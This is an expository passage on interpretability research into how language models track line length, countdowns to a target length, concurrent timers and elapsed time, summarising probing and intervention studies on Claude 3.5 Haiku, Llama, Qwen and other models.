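A mistake in a record of swaps also carries over into every later arrangement. In one of Lee's longest tests, a small model read 43,687 reshufflings while a program kept track of the arrangement. The model misread the 278th, and the arrangement was wrong from there to the end. A story can correct such mistakes, because a sentence that says Ann is in the kitchen gives her location regardless of what the model had recorded before.

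## Keeping count of length and elapsed time while writing

Each token a model writes reduces the space left on the line and the number of tokens left in the sentence. A model can use these quantities only if it updates them at every token. They are easier to study than a character's location because researchers can find the true values by counting.

### Where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs a count of the characters already in it. But its input includes neither the lengths of the tokens nor the maximum width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line,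 Claude predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is the name of the element with atomic number 13. "Aluminum" and the space before it take nine characters, which would bring the line to 51, so Claude starts a new line. If the next word is instead the name of the element with atomic number 50, "tin" fits and Claude writes it on the same line.

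Claude first estimates the number of characters in the line so far. Several attention heads in its first layer attend to the last line break and the recent tokens to determine roughly how many tokens the line contains. They multiply this by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. So Claude recalculates the count at each token instead of adding to a running counter, much as Othello-GPT recalculates its board.

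Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. Word statistics produce the same kind of rippled curve for calendar years. A linear probe reads the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the curve is not straight. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without the very large activations that a straight scale with 150 distinguishable steps would need at one end.

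The curve also lets Claude compare the count with the line width. At each line break, Claude uses a similar curve to store the length of the line that just ended. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one. If both quantities lay on straight scales, the score would be the count times the width, which doesn't peak when the two are close. On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity to line up with the other.

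A circle shows the principle. Suppose that each number n sits at an angle of 2n degrees and that a head turns the counts forward by 16 degrees. For width w and count c, the score is

$$s=\cos(2w-2c-16^\circ)$$

The first head's score is highest when eight characters remain, but it is 0.995 for both five and eleven. A second head that turns the counts by only 4 degrees can distinguish the two, scoring 0.995 for five and 0.951 for eleven. Claude likewise uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output shows how many characters remain.

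Near the end of the network, Claude has a likely next word and represents its length in directions almost perpendicular to those for the space left on the line. The word fits if the remaining space minus its length is at least zero. Because the two quantities have separate directions, a flat boundary divides cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranks a random place with a line break above a random place without one 91% of the time.

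### What the interventions changed

When Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions that hold the character count, Claude's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing six dimensions was enough to control whether Claude broke the line. Editing the two-dimensional estimate of the characters remaining had a similar effect.

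The researchers also made Claude miscount without editing its activations. In records of code changes, a pair of at signs (@@) can mark a place to start counting from, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting @@ into the aluminium example, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction. With most of the 180 pairs of characters the researchers tried, the line break stayed the most likely next token. The @@ also misled Claude when they asked it directly which piece of text was shorter, so Claude seems to use the same mechanism to answer explicit questions about length.

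The count is a stronger case for a representation than the maps and timelines. Claude can't recall it from training, because the text never states it and it changes with every token. As with the Othello board, fixed word associations can't supply it. Changing the count changes the output as expected, and Claude sometimes miscounts, which meets Harding's disputed condition that a representation can be wrong.

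The count describes the page rather than the world, and next-word training rewards it directly in text with fixed-width lines. Claude has also had further training, which could also have produced the skill. However, Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the smallest Pythia base model, with 70 million weights, had learned to predict line breaks, so next-word training is the likely source of the skill, though not necessarily of this exact mechanism. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal replication, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it does the task.

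### Counting down to an end

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in another company's model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it for sentences with a given length and last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, nearly every sentence had exactly the right length. Three attention heads in one layer read the target from the prompt, and their combined output grew steadily as the end of the sentence approached. When the researchers copied the activations for a shorter target into the prompt, the closing word became likely at the shorter length.

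The model can also infer the target length from earlier text. In one test, it had to continue a random string after seeing two others of 30, 40 or 50 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from a prompt that used strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Its representations of position and target length lie on matching curves, as they do in Claude.

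The researchers ran probes built from these heads over 10,000 samples of ordinary text to see where else the model counts down. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The model seems to use one internal quantity for many tasks, which is close to what Marcus asks for. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so for most of these tasks the only evidence is that the heads were active.

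An answer's length is harder to track, because nothing fixes it in advance. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted linear probes for the number of tokens remaining in a model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average errors were:

| Prediction of the tokens remaining | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always the median | 70 tokens |
| Estimate at the end of the question, then count down | 44 tokens |
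| Probe at every token of the answer | 37 tokens |

The predictions in the last row are more accurate than those in the second, so the activations contain information about length that wasn't readable when the answer began. A probe fitted to shuffled labels did little better than guessing the median. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

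In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which usually means it is about to correct itself. At comparable tokens elsewhere, it fell by about one. The rise could reflect a revised forecast, or, as Merzouk and colleagues point out, the probe may simply give a large weight to the word "Wait". A probe could also rely on phrases that typically come near the end of an answer, even if the model hasn't counted anything.

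### Two timers in the same activations

These experiments each follow one quantity, but a model of real text has to follow several at once. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, built 100 documents of 48 short sentences about a house or a field, in English or German. The language switched every three sentences and the topic every four. Each timer counts the sentences since the last switch:

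| Sentence | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| The mountain is high. | 2 | 0 |
| Der Fluss ist breit. | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. | 1 | 2 |

Because three and four have no common factor, every combination of the timers occurs equally often, and a probe for one can't succeed by reading the other. The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, including Llama, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen models, some of them base models and others tuned further. They took the activation at the end of each sentence from a middle layer and removed gradual trends along the document, so that the probe couldn't rely on the sentence's number.

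Linear probes identified the value of the language timer 84% to 96% of the time and that of the topic timer 40% to 53% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because Zhang and Marin-Llobet used only three values of each timer. To check that the probes weren't just detecting a switch as it happened, they left out the sentences where one occurred. The probes still distinguished one sentence since the switch from two in 89% of cases for language and 60% for topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

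They then asked whether the timers are separate. The average activations for a timer's three values define a plane. They erased this plane from the activations, as one would erase a single probe's direction, and then fitted a new probe, so the results show how much information was left for any linear probe to find:

| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
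| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

The researchers used separate documents to find the planes, fit the probes and test them. The pattern also held when the gaps between switches were irregular. With regular gaps, the number of sentences since the last switch also determines when the next one is due, so the pattern could have reflected either.

The planes aren't fully independent. They are closer to each other than unrelated planes would be, and each contains some information about the other timer. Removing one does little harm because the other timer's information is also available elsewhere. The average activation for a pair of timer values a and b is nearly a sum,

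$$\mu(a,b)=m+u_a+v_b+\varepsilon_{ab}$$

where m is the overall average and u and v are the contributions of the two timers. The last term, which depends on the particular combination, accounts for about 10% of the variation, compared with 5% in simulated data with no such term and 50% with shuffled labels. A model that stored each combination separately would have no reason to produce this sum.

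### Changing a timer without changing the output

When Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted activations from the average for one timer value to the average for another, the probe read the new value in 94% of cases, compared with 7% for a random shift of the same size. But shifting the language timer from one to two had no consistent effect on whether the model expected the next sentence to be in the other language. The effect was larger than that of an equal shift in the topic timer in only five of the ten models.

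The models follow the schedule for switching languages. Two sentences after a switch, another is due if the language changes every three sentences but not if it changes every four. After adjusting for differences one sentence earlier, all ten models gave the other language 6 to 63 times higher odds when a switch was due. Something in the network therefore carries information about the schedule to the output.

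The edit may have been too small, because it changed only one token at one middle layer, and later layers can still use the unedited sentences before it. In Othello-GPT, the next layer undid an edit made at a single layer. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting something other than a timer. After a switch to German, attention mixes information from the recent English sentences into the current activation, and their share falls with every new German sentence. A probe could convert that falling share into a count even if the network has no counter, and shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this.

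The experiment also uses artificial documents with short, repeated sentences. In 3,000 written dialogues, three models again represented two timers largely separately, but removing the wrong plane did 13% as much damage as removing the right one. The separation weakened somewhat as the timers' range grew to 51 values. On the evidence so far, the timers meet Harding's requirement of information but not of use.

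### Interference between things held at once

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that models hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. The models performed worse as the number of items grew, although a two-layer transformer trained on the same tasks could solve them perfectly. Recall improved when the researchers suppressed some of the information about the items' content, which supports interference as the cause of the decline.

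In the N-back task, the participant judges whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave it to 15 models. When a model missed a match, the attention heads responsible for the lookup had usually attended to the correct earlier item, so the failure came afterwards, when competing items affected the decision. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that accuracy in recalling the latest value of something falls by roughly the same amount each time the number of outdated values doubles, with no sign of levelling off.

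The two timers may interfere less because they concern different things, whereas in these memory tests the model has to retrieve one of several similar items. A story with five characters in five rooms is more like the tests. Interference could therefore explain some of the mistakes that Marcus attributes to missing world models, since a model may hold the right value but have trouble using it.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that when Llama-3.2 miscounted repeated words, a linear probe could still read the correct count from the layer where the wrong answer formed. For some models, separating the words with commas instead of spaces corrected the answer.

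### Text, story and clock

All these counts measure position in the text, which a transformer can work out because it receives the tokens in order. But time within a story can jump ahead a decade in three words ("ten years later") or go backwards in a flashback. A model has to infer story time from what the words mean, so an accurate count of sentences is no evidence that it can. The evidence on dates of historical figures doesn't show whether it can either, because those dates stay fixed as a story proceeds.

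Real elapsed time may leave no trace in the text. The model receives the same tokens whether a user sends a given message after ten seconds or after a weekend. The network doesn't run between messages, so it has nothing to count during the gap.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes what a model could infer anyway. While writing, it could estimate the time taken as

$$t\approx\frac{n}{v}$$

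where n is the number of tokens written and v is its speed. At 50 tokens per second, 600 tokens take 12 seconds. But the speed depends on the computers that run the model, which the text doesn't describe. The length of a user's message is an even poorer guide, since someone can paste a long passage in a moment.

Models don't seem to estimate well how long their own tasks will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long 68 tasks would take them. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, probably because the text they learned from describes how long such tasks take people. They predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. When the harder-sounding of two tasks was quicker, GPT-5 ordered them correctly only 18% of the time. Knowing facts about durations evidently doesn't enable a model to measure how long its own work takes.

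### Feeding in elapsed time

The simplest remedy is to write the time into the prompt. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, instead fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They encoded the seconds as a sine and cosine at each of 15 scales, plus a logarithm. This works like a clock with 15 hands, the fastest taking about 13 seconds to go round and the slowest 44 days. At nearly every layer, the encoding then scales and shifts the activation:

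$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\gamma\,h+\beta)$$

The encoding determines γ and β, and α sets how strongly each number in the activation changes. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only the added parts, 0.3% of the total.

The prompt describes a situation in which the right action depends on the time. If a stored result is valid for an hour, for example, the model should reuse it after twenty minutes but refresh it after two hours. These are the accuracies with four options to choose from:

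| Time information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True time through the added channel | 93% |
| Channel set to zero | 55% |
| Time from another example | 33% |
| Time in the prompt, with training for that format | 99% |

When the channel carried the wrong time, the model chose the action that fitted that time in about 90% of the cases where this was possible. It clearly used the signal, but the external clock did all the timekeeping, and Siavoshian and colleagues do not claim that the model tracks time by itself. Their training also rewarded the model for using the clock, so the result isn't evidence about next-word training. Accuracy fell to 51% on one kind of decision that had appeared in training only in combination with others.

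Many facts are true only for a while, so a model also needs to relate the current time to the facts it has stored. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts such as a user's preference changing from Boston to Seattle. They trained the facts into a small set of added weights and supplied the current time through the same kind of channel. The model then had to answer for a time before the change and a time after it, with no dates in the text.

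The required calculation is simple. If a is the current time and b the time when the model learned the fact, both on the same clock hand, then

$$\sin(a-b)=\sin a\cos b-\cos a\sin b$$

The channel can multiply activations by the encoding of the current time, so it could compute this difference if the activations contained b. In an earlier test, the added weights let the model recall 92 of 100 facts. But at an age of seven days, which the researchers had left out of training, the model answered none of 62 before-and-after pairs correctly. It got 59 right with the full dated history in the prompt, and all 62 with a search that supplied four dated records.
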